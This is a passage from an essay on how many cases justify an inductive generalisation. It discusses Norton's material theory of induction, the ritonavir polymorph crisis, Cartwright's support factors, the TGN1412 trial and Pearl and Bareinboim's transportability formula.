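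Nisbett and colleagues found a similar but statistically weaker difference in Michigan. They think it arises because people know how varied their own group is and assume that members of other groups are more alike. If so, the viewers were more confident about the group they knew less about. Someone who has never noticed differences within a group should be unsure how uniform it is, which is different from having evidence that it is uniform.

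People can also trust a small sample of their own experience too much. In another of the Michigan experiments, 157 students advised David, who was choosing between two colleges. His friends at a small college liked it, while his friends at an Ivy League university had many complaints. David then spent a day at each and preferred the university. Of the students who read this version, 74 per cent recommended the university.

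Other students read that David had chosen what to see at random from long lists of classes and places, and only 56 per cent of them recommended the university. They should have given his visits more weight, because choosing at random made the visits better evidence. The mention of chance seems to have reminded them how varied a university is and how little of it anyone can see in a day. When Nisbett and colleagues let people compare the two versions directly, more of them preferred the random one.

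Experience of how much something varies may help people allow for that variation. The same 157 students each considered one of two problems. In one, a football coach finds that most players who are brilliant at try-outs turn out to be only somewhat better than the rest. In the other, a theatre director finds the same with actors at auditions. The statistical explanation is that the brilliant performers had an unusually good day when they were tested. Of the students with experience of the activity in their problem (team sports or acting), 57 per cent preferred this explanation, compared with 31 per cent of those without. But the students were not randomly assigned this experience, so those who had it may have differed from the others in other ways.

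Teaching can also help. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, gave people short lessons on the law of large numbers, the principle that a large random sample usually resembles the population more closely than a small one. Afterwards they gave better answers to a wide range of everyday problems. Those who had seen worked examples only about objectively measurable things, such as sports results, improved just as much on problems about personal impressions. But a lesson about sample size would not have helped the commuter with her September forecast.

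### Broad conclusions in published research

Researchers also generalise without giving good reasons. *Hasty Generalizations Are Pervasive in Experimental Philosophy* (Peters and Lemeire, 2023) examined 171 studies, published between 2017 and 2023, of how people respond to philosophical questions and thought experiments. Most of the studies had tested only Western participants, but the researchers drew conclusions about people elsewhere without justifying the step. Peters and Lemeire found no evidence that studies with broader conclusions had larger or more varied samples.

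An experimental philosopher could reasonably draw a broad conclusion from a small Western sample if she had good evidence that people everywhere respond alike, so the lack of a link between breadth of conclusion and sample size would not by itself show that the authors were overconfident. The more serious problem is that they gave no such evidence. Their conclusions may still be true, but a reader cannot tell which are safe to apply in Lagos or Osaka.

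The island experiment has the same limitation. Its participants were 46 students at one American university, though Nisbett and colleagues wrote about how people in general reason. It can't show whether people with less schooling, or from places where few people have heard of chemical elements, would be as confident about floridium.

Everyday language makes it easy to leave such limits out. Researchers often write sentences like "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which don't specify how many patients benefit or which ones. Linguists call these generics. Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The Language of Generalization*, point out that people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" although only a tiny fraction of mosquitoes do, and "robins lay eggs" although only females do. In their model, a listener estimates how widespread a property is from the sentence and what she already believes about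 such properties. A doctor who knows how much patients differ may therefore interpret the sentence about statins more cautiously than a patient who doesn't. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, warn that generics can lead to overgeneralisation when audiences interpret them differently.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested how well ten language models' summaries kept to the scope of the original studies. Across 4,900 summaries, some models were nearly five times as likely as human writers to overgeneralise the findings, and asking for accuracy made the problem worse, according to Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*.

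## Norton's theory that local facts license inductions, 2003–2026

The students who generalised from one sample of floridium relied on a belief that samples of an element are alike. Whether they were right to rely on it depends on how alike such samples are, which is a question for chemists. Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that the strength of any induction depends in this way on facts about its subject matter, never on the form of the argument.

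### Bismuth and wax

Norton's main example is a pair of inferences of the form "some A are B, so all A are B". The first is "some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do", and the second is "some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do". Chemistry textbooks routinely rely on inferences like the first when they give an element's melting point based on a few samples. The second is fragile because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons, and a candle from another maker may melt at 60 °C.

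A general rule of induction needs a condition that allows the inference about bismuth and rules out the one about wax. Requiring the A's to form a uniform class would have to mean "uniform in the property we are generalising about", since samples of bismuth differ in shape and size, and samples of wax all float on water. But that condition is circular, because it tells us to generalise where generalising works. We could instead explain bismuth's uniformity by its atoms, but that is a fact of chemistry and doesn't tell us when to generalise about crows or elections.

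The American philosopher W. V. Quine responded to Goodman's puzzle about "grue" by pointing out that "green" names a natural kind and "grue" does not. Norton replies that nobody has a general account of which kinds are natural. In practice people look at the main terms of current scientific theories, so they again consult facts about particular subjects. Requiring natural kinds also can't separate strong inductions from weak ones. Bismuth and crows are both good candidates for natural kinds, yet we can learn far more about other bismuth from one piece than about other crows from one crow.

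Norton therefore gives up looking for a general condition. He says the inference about bismuth is justified because samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties. No such fact holds for wax. He calls such facts material postulates and says that each licenses inductions within its own domain, hence his slogan "All induction is local."

Norton thinks that any principle broad enough to license every induction will be either too vague to use or false somewhere. Mill's principle that nature is uniform is true only if we don't specify how it is uniform, and then we can't use it to tell why a few samples support a generalisation about bismuth but not about wax. In 1948 Russell proposed more specific principles, one of which denied that things can act on each other at a distance. Norton points out that if all induction depended on this, nobody could learn anything by induction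 in a universe where things did act at a distance.

Norton extends the argument to other rules of scientific reasoning. When a straight line and a more complicated curve both fit a few points on a graph, people usually choose the line because it is simpler. But a growing colony of bacteria gives a curve if we plot its size against time, and a straight line if we plot the logarithm of its size. Norton thinks scientists choose well because they know which laws apply, so they try exponential curves for growth and waves for anything that goes in cycles.

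In a randomised trial, a fact about how the investigators divided the patients licenses the induction. This also helps explain random sampling, which supports a generalisation even when nobody knows which circumstances matter. A pollster who draws names at random may know almost nothing about why people vote as they do, but she knows how she chose them, and on Norton's theory that is also a local fact. The knowledge that replaces a large number of cases, or makes a large number worth having, can therefore be about how the cases were chosen rather than about the class they come from.

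### Learning more instead of repeating

Norton calls the danger of accepting a false conclusion inductive risk. We can hardly judge this risk if we rely on the bare rule "some A are B, so all A are B", since the rule works for bismuth but fails for wax. Once we identify the material postulate, we can investigate that instead. A chemist who doubts the melting point given for bismuth could melt a hundred more pieces from the same supplier, but she would learn more by checking that the metal is an element and finding out how much samples of other elements vary.

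Facts of this kind can also show whether repeated failures mean that a task is impossible. For centuries alchemists failed to turn lead into gold, and chemists long failed to make organic substances from inorganic ones. Counting the failures could not show which task was impossible. Chemists later learned that chemical reactions never change one element into another, which explains why the alchemists failed and why any other chemical method would fail too. They found no such barrier between inorganic and organic matter, and in 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea from an inorganic salt.

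In the limiting case, the evidence and the material postulate together entail the conclusion, so the last step carries no risk at all. Norton's example is Newton's argument about gravity. Suppose the pull of the sun weakens with distance *r* as 1/*r*ⁿ. Newton showed that a planet in a nearly circular orbit then travels from its nearest point to its farthest through an angle of

180° / √(3 − *n*)

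If *n* is 2, this is 180°, and the planet returns to its nearest point after exactly one turn. If *n* were 2.1, it would be almost 190°, and the orbit would swing round by more than 19° with each turn. The planets' orbits hardly swing at all, so *n* must be 2 or extremely close to it. One planet is enough to show this, at least at its distance from the sun.

The risk remains, because Newton took it when he accepted the laws of motion used in the proof. The small unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit would fit a law of gravity with an exponent of about 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. Physicists eventually gave up both that exponent and Newton's mechanics.

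In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), Norton applies the same thinking to repeated experiments. He denies that there is any general principle by which repeating an experiment strengthens its result. When repetition does help, he thinks this is because of background facts specific to the case. For instance, comparing Strouse's three cells of gallium could show that one was contaminated, but if a hundred cells had been measured with the same faulty thermometer, all the measurements would have shared its error.

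### Two hundred and forty good batches

The chemical example is less secure than it looks. Norton says elements are only "generally" uniform, because some, such as sulphur, have several forms with different melting points. Gallium does too. Its other crystal forms appear when small amounts of the liquid are cooled far below the usual freezing point, and one melts at about −16 °C.

A chemist could repair the postulate by restricting it to samples with the same crystal form. But to generalise from one sample, she would then need to know which form the others will take, and that can change suddenly, as it did with the HIV drug ritonavir.

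The American company Abbott Laboratories discovered ritonavir in 1992 and began selling it in 1996. Abbott's own chemists, Chemburkar, Bauer and colleagues (2000), report in *Dealing with the Impact of Ritonavir Polymorphs on the Late Stages* that only one crystal form was known when the company applied for approval, and that attempts to find others had failed. The capsules contained a nearly saturated solution of the drug, and Abbott checked that the contents of every batch would dissolve properly.

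Abbott had made about 240 batches without a failure on the test when ten failed in a row in late May and early June 1998. Steve Lichter, a manufacturing director at the company, gave this account at a briefing in October 1998, which the International Association of Physicians in AIDS Care's *Norvir Advisory* (1998) transcribes. Chemburkar and colleagues date the first failures to early 1998 and give no total for the earlier batches. By Laplace's rule, a run of 240 successes gives the next batch a 99.6 per cent chance of passing.

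The failed capsules contained a second crystal form, which Abbott called Form II. It had the same chemical composition as the original Form I, but its molecules packed together differently. Chemburkar and colleagues found that it was only about a fifth as soluble as Form I in cold mixtures of alcohol and water. It also melted at about 125 °C, compared with 122 °C for Form I. A careful measurement on one pure sample in 1997 would therefore have given a melting point that didn't hold for all pure ritonavir.

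Abbott then moved production to a second line, and Form II soon appeared there. It rebuilt that line with new tanks, pipes and air filters, but the first batch of capsules still contained crystals. Within days, every lot the company's laboratory made was Form II. A team that had handled Form II visited the Italian factory, which soon began producing it too.

The likely explanation is that a trace of a more stable crystal form can act as a seed, causing other molecules to crystallise in the same way. Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein estimate in *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* (2015) that a speck too small to see could contain up to ten billion such seeds. They describe a similar case, the ulcer drug ranitidine. After nearly four years of development, a batch made on 15 April 1980 contained a new form, and soon the same process no longer produced the old one. In 1993, however, chemists at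 Oxford obtained the old form three times with the original recipe, starting from material they had made themselves.

All 240 of Abbott's good batches therefore shared a relevant circumstance, the absence of Form II seeds, and nobody knew that it mattered. This fits the claim that predictions fail because of unknown circumstances, and it is more than an after-the-fact excuse because Abbott's chemists could test the effect of seeds directly. They got Form I when they kept Form II out of a solution and added crystals of Form I, but they got Form II if any Form II was present in an ordinary crystallisation.

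They had less success in explaining why Form II appeared when it did. They found no correlation between its appearance and the drug's purity, acidity or other properties they checked. They had changed one washing step, but at least a dozen lots made after the change had gone into capsules without trouble. Lichter doubted that anyone would ever know for certain. One later suggestion is that the first crystals of Form II grew on the surface of a breakdown product of the drug.

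Norton can accommodate much of this. Chemists already knew that many compounds have more than one crystal form, so the local facts gave less support to the prediction about the 241st batch than Laplace's rule did. Another thousand batches made in the same way might only have delayed the discovery. In *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape*, Iuzzolino, Kelly and colleagues (2025) came closer to Norton's advice by using a computer to work out which crystal structures the molecule could form and how stable each would be. They calculated that Form II was the most stable at room temperature and about half as soluble as Form I. They argue that, with this information, Abbott would have looked for Form II and chosen a safer formulation.

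This prediction was made in hindsight, using methods that did not exist in the 1990s. The calculation covered only the most common kinds of structure and would have missed another form of ritonavir discovered later, which has a more complicated repeating unit. It also could not show whether or when a predicted form would appear. Sacchi, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance*, found that grinding can reverse which of the two forms is more stable, so their relative stability also depends on how a manufacturer treats the crystals.

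A large number of cases can still help if the cases vary enough. Iuzzolino and colleagues point to a later screen of about 2,000 crystallisation experiments, which produced Form II although Form II was not its target. The comparison with the 240 batches is imperfect, because Form II already existed by then and stray seeds may have helped. But running such a screen is like following Keynes's advice to vary the cases, which is most useful to people who don't yet know which facts they are missing.

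### Must the scientist know the fact?

Norton wrote that material postulates justify inductions "whether the inducing scientist is aware of them or not". Later in the same paper he wrote that to learn something by induction "we must already know a fact". Skeels argues in *A Tale of Two Nortons* that these are two different theories.

Suppose that in 1600 two people who know no chemistry each melt one sample, one of bismuth and one of wax, and each generalises to all samples of that substance. If the facts alone are enough to justify an induction, the person with the bismuth is justified and the person with the wax is not, although neither can tell the two cases apart. Skeels objects that neither person then has any way to decide whether to generalise. He adds that defenders of general rules could use the same solution, by saying that "some A are B, so all A are B" is justified whenever the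 world happens to make it reliable.

Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, thinks the theory is stronger for fitting either view of justification. However, only facts that people know or reasonably believe can help them decide how many cases to collect. In 1997 it was a fact that ritonavir could take a second form, but no chemist at Abbott could have used that fact to set a safe number of test batches.

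### A chain of licensing facts

If the scientist must know the postulate, she must have learned it somehow. Chemists discovered by induction that samples of an element are alike, so on Norton's theory they needed another material postulate for that induction, and another for the induction behind it. In 2003 he argued that nobody had shown this regress to be harmful. He regarded tracing the figure for bismuth back to facts about elements, and those facts to earlier experiments, as ordinary scientific work. Defending a general rule by its past successes, he argued, is different, because it needs a second rule to generalise from those successes, a third to defend the second, and so on without end. He left open where his own chains of inductions stop and admitted that serious problems could arise there, but suggested that they might end harmlessly in plain facts of experience.

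Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, argues that they can't end there. He asks us to consider somebody who is about to learn her first fact by induction. She knows what she has observed, what follows from it by deduction, and perhaps some truths that need no experience. Suppose she has melted three lumps of bismuth. To conclude anything about a fourth, she must already know a material postulate, but postulates such as "samples of an element are alike" go far beyond her observations. She could only have learned one by induction, so she can never make her first induction.

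Norton claimed that his theory has an advantage over others in answering Hume, and Kelly objects that it has none. Kelly is not a sceptic about induction, doesn't think a theory of induction has to answer Hume, and finds Norton's theory attractive in several respects.

In 2014 Norton replied that Kelly's argument assumes that knowledge is built like a tower, with each layer resting only on layers closer to observation. He compared mature science to an arch, in which the stones hold one another up. In his example, which Skeels repeats, astronomers have a limited number of observed positions for Venus, and infinitely many curves would pass through them. They choose an ellipse because Newton's law of gravity implies one, but the planets' closed elliptical orbits are also evidence for Newton's law. Norton develops this answer in his second volume, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*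 (2024), where he allows scientists to adopt a hypothesis provisionally as long as they find support for it later.

One objection is that false beliefs can support one another too. Norton's example is partly protected against this, because observations could have contradicted the beliefs involved. If Venus's orbit had swung round by 19° on every circuit, astronomers could not have kept both the closed ellipse and the inverse-square law, and Mercury's much smaller turning did eventually count against Newton. Somebody who shares Hume's doubts can accept this about past observations and still ask why tomorrow's should fit. Skeels makes the related objection that Hume's problem concerns the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Even if beliefs can justify one another by fitting together, he says, Norton hasn't shown that circular support is harmless in that step.

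The arch fits established sciences better than new ones. Nineteenth-century chemists could check a surprising melting point against atomic weights, crystal shapes and the behaviour of related elements. A researcher studying a kind of event that has happened only a few times has fewer results to check against, and may have to rely on a postulate with little independent support.

### Whether every rule is local

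Kelly also questions whether induction can be entirely local. He trusts *The Wall Street Journal* more than the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, because he knows it is more reliable. Everybody agrees that he needs facts about those two papers. But a traditional philosopher would add that he is also applying a wider rule, perhaps that we should give more weight to sources with better records, and that this rule doesn't depend on any facts about newspapers.

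Such a philosopher would prefer to test Norton's theory on cases where scientists have little background knowledge. Kelly cites Marc Lange, who collected examples from astronomy and large-scale ecology in which scientists with hardly any theory to guide them extended a pattern to unexamined cases. If those inductions were good, it is hard to say which local fact licensed them.

Kelly sees a difficulty for the traditional view as well. For any rule of induction, we can imagine getting evidence that it is unreliable in our world, and it would then be foolish to keep using it. Nobody could get similar evidence against a valid form of deduction. This suggests that even very general rules of induction depend on facts, though perhaps on facts about a much wider domain than bismuth or newspapers.

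Daniel Steel objected in 2005 that disputes about induction depend on norms as well as facts. Two doctors might agree on every detail of a small trial and still disagree about whether to accept its result, because one is more worried about giving patients a useless drug and the other about withholding a good one. More facts about the drug may not settle how much evidence they should demand. Norton could answer that the doctors disagree about what to do, not about how strongly the trial supports the drug. But people who ask how many cases are enough usually have a decision to make, so they need to know how bad a mistake would be as well as how uniform the class is.

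### Can the facts go into the prior?

Bayesians, who measure support by changes in probability, can answer the example of bismuth and wax by saying that one general rule covers both cases and that facts about chemistry belong in the prior probabilities.

Suppose a chemist thinks it 98 per cent likely that all samples of bismuth share a melting point, but only 2 per cent likely that all samples of wax do. If a substance is not uniform, she gives two samples a one in 50 chance of melting at the same temperature. She tests two samples of each substance, and each pair melts at the same temperature. Applying Bayes's theorem in both cases raises the probability that the substance is uniform to 99.96 per cent for bismuth, but only to about 50 per cent for wax.

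Norton would point out that the 98 and the 2 came from chemistry. He makes a similar point about swans. If *H* is "all swans are white" and *E* is "this swan is white", we can't tell whether *E* supports *H* until we specify P(*E* | not-*H*), the chance of finding a white swan if not all swans are white. The probability calculus does not supply that number. Norton says that each way of filling in such numbers produces a small inductive logic suited to one domain, which is close to what he means by local induction.

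The two sides therefore agree on a good deal about how many cases are enough. Both say that a generalisation about bismuth needs fewer samples than one about wax because of what chemists know. They disagree about whether the probability calculus applies everywhere. Norton admires probabilistic methods, writing, "When they are applicable, they are wonders." But he thinks that anyone who uses them must show that the facts of the domain support their use, as the physics of a tossed coin does.

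Norton's counterexamples come mostly from physics. In the steady-state theory of cosmology, now abandoned, hydrogen atoms appear at random throughout an infinite space, with no region favoured. If we give every cubic mile the same positive probability, however small, the total is infinite, but probabilities have to add up to one. If we give every cubic mile zero, the usual rule for adding infinitely many probabilities makes the total zero. Some Bayesians avoid this by relaxing one of the standard axioms. Such cases are a problem for the claim that the probability calculus is universal, but they hardly affect its use for metals or patients, of which there are finitely many.

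Bayesians are no better able to answer Hume. Kelly notes that many of them concede this, because their priors already include the assumption that the world is one where induction tends to work.

### The dome

Richard Dawid, a philosopher of physics, used one of Norton's own thought experiments to give an example of an induction that seems reasonable even though no local fact could license it.

Peden describes the set-up. A tiny mass sits at rest on top of a perfectly smooth dome, whose surface at distance *r* from the top, measured along the surface, has dropped by (2/3*g*)*r*^(3/2), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With this shape, Newton's laws give the mass an acceleration of √*r* along the surface. One solution is that it stays at the top for ever. Another is that it stays until some time *T* and then slides off, so that

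*r* = (*t* − *T*)⁴ / 144

at any later time *t*. Nothing in the laws fixes *T* or the direction of the slide, or even makes one value more probable than another.

If experimenters could build the dome and ran the experiment 20,000 times, and the mass slid off after 16.8 seconds each time, most people would expect the same on the next trial. But the only relevant theory gives no reason to expect any particular time, so it is unclear what the material postulate could be.

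Norton replied that the experimenters could conclude that Newton's laws are incomplete, in which case whatever new physics they adopt will supply the postulate. Or they could remain certain that the laws are complete, in which case they should expect nothing in particular, like a gambler who has just seen a long run of black on a roulette wheel but knows that the spins are independent. Peden supports Norton's theory but rejects both replies. The regular pattern is no evidence against the old laws, because they did not make it improbable. The experimenters also differ from the gambler, because they have no probabilities for the dome like those the gambler has for the wheel.

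Peden's own defence uses a fact about large samples. Of all the possible sets of 20,000 trials from any finite population, more than 99 per cent contain a given result in the same proportion as the whole population, to within one percentage point. So unless the experimenters know of some bias in their sample, they have reason to think it representative, and can conclude that almost all trials turn out the same way. He argues that this counts as a local fact because it concerns the population of trials on this particular dome.

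That may save the theory from Dawid's example, but only by admitting a license that is available for almost any large sample. The license applies to crows as well as to elements and doesn't help with a single piece of bismuth, so it can't explain why a generalisation about crows needs so many more cases than one about an element. The step from "most possible samples are representative" to "this one probably is" also needs care when people take the cases that happen to come first. Abbott's 240 good batches, for instance, were all made before Form II appeared.

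## Carrying a causal result to a new population, 1989–2026

Abbott's chemists only had to predict the next batch of the same drug. People who use trial results usually have to apply them to a different population, such as patients outside the trial hospital or villages in another country.

A well-run randomised trial gives good evidence that a treatment worked for the people who took part. Researchers call this internal validity. A result has external validity if it also holds for people outside the trial. Evans and Thébault (2020), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, note that internal validity is typically necessary for external validity but not sufficient. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike, apart from chance differences, but it doesn't make either group resemble people outside the trial.

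White (2009), in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation*, cites trials in Kenya, South Africa and Uganda which found that circumcision reduced men's risk of catching HIV by between 30 and over 50 per cent. Although the three countries' results agreed, White points out that circumcision would have no such effect in a community where every man used condoms, because there would be hardly any infections left to prevent.

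### Capacities and support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has spent decades studying what we can infer about one place from a result in another. In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), she argued that causes have capacities, which are stable powers to contribute to an effect. Aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches, even though some headaches persist after people take it. Capacities are close to what Mill called tendencies.

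One of her examples, taken from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, is the contraceptive pill. The pill can cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancy, which can also cause them. The pill may therefore reduce clots among women who would otherwise often become pregnant, but it increases them among women who would not become pregnant anyway. Trials in the two groups could give opposite results even though the pill has the same capacities in both.

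A cause may also need other conditions to be in place to have its effect. Cartwright calls these support factors. Striking a match, for example, lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen around it.

A simple equation shows how they affect a trial. Suppose that the outcome for person *i* is

yᵢ = wᵢ + bᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the person gets the treatment and 0 if not, wᵢ is what the outcome would be without it, and bᵢ is how much the treatment changes the outcome. The value of bᵢ depends on that person's support factors. Random assignment makes the average of *w* about the same in both groups, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average of *b*.

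If half the participants in a trial have the support factors and gain ten points each, and the other half gain nothing, the average effect will be about five points. The same treatment would have an average effect of ten points in a place where everybody had the support factors, and no effect where nobody did.

According to Cartwright, anyone who wants to copy a successful programme therefore also needs to know that the treatment can play the same causal role in the new place, and that enough people there have the support factors. The original trial can't establish either.

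The claim that a treatment has a stable capacity is itself a generalisation that needs evidence. For aspirin, the evidence includes trials in many kinds of patient and knowledge of the chemical reaction that aspirin blocks. One successful trial of a new way of teaching reading is much weaker evidence of a capacity, since the pupils may have improved only because their teachers were unusually keen on the method.

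### A nutrition programme in two countries

*Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, made one example of missing support factors well known. The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project began in southern India in 1980. Health workers weighed young children, gave food to those who needed it, and taught mothers to make better use of what they had. Cartwright (2012) reports that the project covered rural areas with about nine million people. Evaluators at the World Bank, which supported the project, attributed between half and three-quarters of the fall in malnutrition there to the project and other nutrition programmes.

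The Bank then supported a project in Bangladesh on the same model. The project ran in villages from 1996 to 2002 and cost about $66 million. According to the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), more than 90 per cent of young children in the project areas attended weighing sessions at least sometimes, and the project's own records showed large falls in severe malnutrition.

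But when the charity Save the Children compared project areas with other areas in 2002, it found severe malnutrition in 11 per cent of young children inside the project and 12 per cent outside. White explains that malnutrition was falling throughout the country because rice harvests and incomes were rising and rice was getting cheaper. The Bank's evaluators found that the extra food helped the most malnourished children but made very little difference overall.

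Cartwright and Hardie blamed differences in who controlled a household's food. The project taught mothers how to feed their children, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and a wife who lived with her mother-in-law was under her authority in the women's side of the household. They thought a mother's control over her child's food was a support factor that was present in Tamil Nadu but often missing in Bangladesh. They also thought the designers had described the cause too narrowly. If the project worked in Tamil Nadu because it taught whoever controlled the food, the same idea might have worked in Bangladesh by teaching husbands and mothers-in-law.

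These facts about households came from White, who had prepared the Bank's assessment. He learned about the role of mothers-in-law from anthropological studies, then looked for its effects in survey data. In the more conservative parts of the country, women who lived with their mothers-in-law were less likely to take part. Members of one focus group said they might follow the advice once their mothers-in-law had died. This is better evidence than an untested explanation devised after the failure, because it includes a comparison between women within the same project.

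It still can't show that mothers-in-law were the main reason for the disappointing result. Only a minority of the women lived with one, although White calls that minority sizeable. He also found several other problems. When the World Bank evaluators showed growth charts to ten of the project's community workers, none recognised the chart of a child growing normally. More than two-thirds of the children who qualified for extra food did not get it. In the project areas, 94 per cent of mothers said they knew to avoid hard work during pregnancy, but only 53 per cent avoided it.

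The Bank's assessment attributed the difference from Tamil Nadu mainly to poor implementation, especially in training the community workers, and to mothers' lack of resources. It treated mothers-in-law as a lesser influence. White and Masset (2007), in *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition*, likewise attributed the gap between what women knew and what they did to a lack of time and other resources.

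Even the two results are open to dispute. White notes that no evaluation of the Tamil Nadu project had been rigorous by the standards of 2009. Levinson and Rohde (2005), responding to an article critical of the Bangladesh project, called the article's data flawed and its conclusions biased.

Mill would have recognised the difficulty, since we can't tell which difference mattered when two places differ in customs, wealth and the quality of their health workers. In a later trial in Bangladesh, husbands and mothers-in-law were invited to some of the lessons, and families also received cash. The Communication Initiative reports that the combination increased children's height for their age by a quarter of a standard deviation. That gain could be due to the lessons for relatives, as Cartwright and Hardie could argue, or to the cash, as the Bank's evaluators could.

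Both explanations suggest that the designers should have learned more about Bangladesh before they began. In *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, Heaver (2002) lists intensive analysis before the design stage among the reasons that programme succeeded. In its own 1985 study in Bangladesh, the Bank had attributed malnutrition mainly to poverty. The designers still chose to concentrate on changing mothers' behaviour, and the later assessment found little sign that local research had affected their plan.

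### The extrapolator's circle

Learning about the target population in this way can seem to defeat the purpose of the original experiment. Researchers study a drug in animals because they can't safely begin with people. To apply the result to people, they need to know that the drug works the same way in both. But if they knew how it worked in people, they wouldn't need the animal study. Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

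Steel's solution was to compare mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Investigators first work out in animals the steps by which a cause produces its effect. They then use what they know about the species to decide which steps might differ in humans, and check those. They can often save more work by comparing a late step. If any earlier difference would have to show up there, and the late step is alike in both species, they don't need to check the earlier ones.

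His main example was aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds that grow on peanuts and maize. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant, so we can't predict its effect in people from the animal experiments alone. The livers of both species turn aflatoxin into a substance that damages DNA, but mice neutralise that substance much faster. Laboratory studies of human liver tissue suggest that people resemble rats in this respect. The investigators could therefore conclude, without giving aflatoxin to anyone, that it probably causes cancer in people, and they needed to know about only a few steps in the human liver.

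Evans and Thébault give a more general reason for thinking that the circle need not be vicious. Someone who doubts all induction will not accept one inductive argument in support of another, but a scientist who doubts only the step from laboratory to target can reasonably accept independent evidence for that step. One of their examples is the nuclear reactions in the cores of stars. Nobody can experiment on a star's core, so physicists understand these reactions largely through experiments on Earth. They have checked their account of the sun by detecting the neutrinos that its reactions should produce.

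Steel's method depends on knowing where species are likely to differ. That is a generalisation from earlier comparisons, and it can be wrong for a new drug.

### Six volunteers in London

A 2006 trial of TGN1412 went wrong in this way. The German company TeGenero had developed the drug to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, in which the immune system attacks the body. It was an antibody that strongly activated T cells, a kind of white blood cell, by binding to the receptor CD28 on their surface. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, studies in mice had led researchers to expect that it would mainly produce regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells.

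TeGenero had good reasons for testing the drug in monkeys next. As *TGN1412* explains, the part of CD28 outside the cell, where the drug binds, is identical in humans and the two macaque species the researchers chose. Other receptors that affect the response to antibodies are also very similar. The monkeys received repeated doses of 5 to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without obvious serious harm.

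On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, received 0.1 milligrams of the drug per kilogram of body weight, a five-hundredth of the highest dose given to the monkeys. All six developed a cytokine storm, a dangerous flood of the chemical signals immune cells use to activate one another. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that they were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours. At least four had several failing organs. All six survived, but some had permanent injuries, and one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

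The small dose gave much less protection than it seemed to. A British expert group later estimated that it was enough to occupy about 90 per cent of the volunteers' CD28 receptors. TeGenero had calculated its safety margin from the dose that monkeys tolerated, which was a poor guide if monkeys did not respond to the drug as humans did.

At first some researchers suspected that CD28 differed slightly between the species. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (2008) ruled this out for the part of CD28 that the drug binds, which was identical to the human version in all 25 monkeys examined. The drug bound to monkey T cells about as well as to human ones, but the monkey cells did not show the rise in calcium that is an early sign of activation in human cells.

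A fuller explanation followed in 2010. People have many effector memory T cells, which remain in the body after an infection and release cytokines quickly when activated. In humans these cells carry CD28, so TGN1412 could activate them, but the monkeys' cells had lost it. This explanation may also be incomplete. *Living in LALA land*, a 2024 review, argues that researchers have underestimated the role of Fc receptors, which bind an antibody's tail.

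TeGenero had in effect compared the mechanism at one stage, the receptor, and had correctly found it to be the same. The important difference was which cells carried the receptor. Steel's advice to compare a late stage could have exposed this difference, because cytokine release depends on all the earlier steps and researchers can measure it in blood cells outside the body. But human cells released few cytokines when researchers simply added the drug to them. British government scientists later got a strong response from human cells by first fixing the drug to a surface, whereas monkey cells did not respond even to the fixed drug. Steel's method could therefore have worked, but only if researchers had thought to use a test like this one.

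Testing more monkeys would not have revealed the danger, because all of them would have lacked CD28 on the same cells. The first human volunteer would have been enough to reveal it, but the men received the drug about ten minutes apart, and the first symptoms took about an hour to appear. If the researchers had waited a day after treating the first man, they would not have treated the other five.

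A Russian company later tested the drug in people again, starting at a thousandth of the London dose. None of the volunteers had a cytokine storm.

### A formula for moving a result

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim asked when researchers can calculate what an experiment would show in a population where nobody has run it. They call this transportability. In *External Validity* (2014), they complained that researchers tend to list general threats to such inferences and "make assumptions in private". They wanted to state those assumptions exactly.

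In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the same treatment in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant circumstance that differs, the answer is

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)

P stands for probabilities in the studied population, Los Angeles, and P∗ for those in the target population, New York. The treatment is *x*, and the outcome, for instance recovery, is *y*. The notation do(*x*) means that somebody gives people the treatment, as in an experiment, rather than just observing those who chose it. Each *z* is an age group, and Σ_z means adding up the results for all age groups.

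P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of recovery among treated people of a given age in the Los Angeles trial, and P∗(z) is the proportion of New Yorkers of that age. We multiply the two for each age group and add the results. A census can supply the New York ages, so nobody has to repeat the experiment there.

Suppose 60 per cent of young people recover with a drug and 50 per cent without it, while 32 per cent of old people recover with it and 30 per cent without it. The drug's effect is then 10 percentage points in the young and 2 in the old. The table gives the results for two cities with different proportions of young people. To find the effect in each city, we use the formula once for people who get the drug and once for people who don't, and subtract.

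| | Young | Old | Studied city, 80% young | Target city, 20% young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover with the drug | 60% | 32% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| Recover without it | 50% | 30% | 46.0% | 34.0% |
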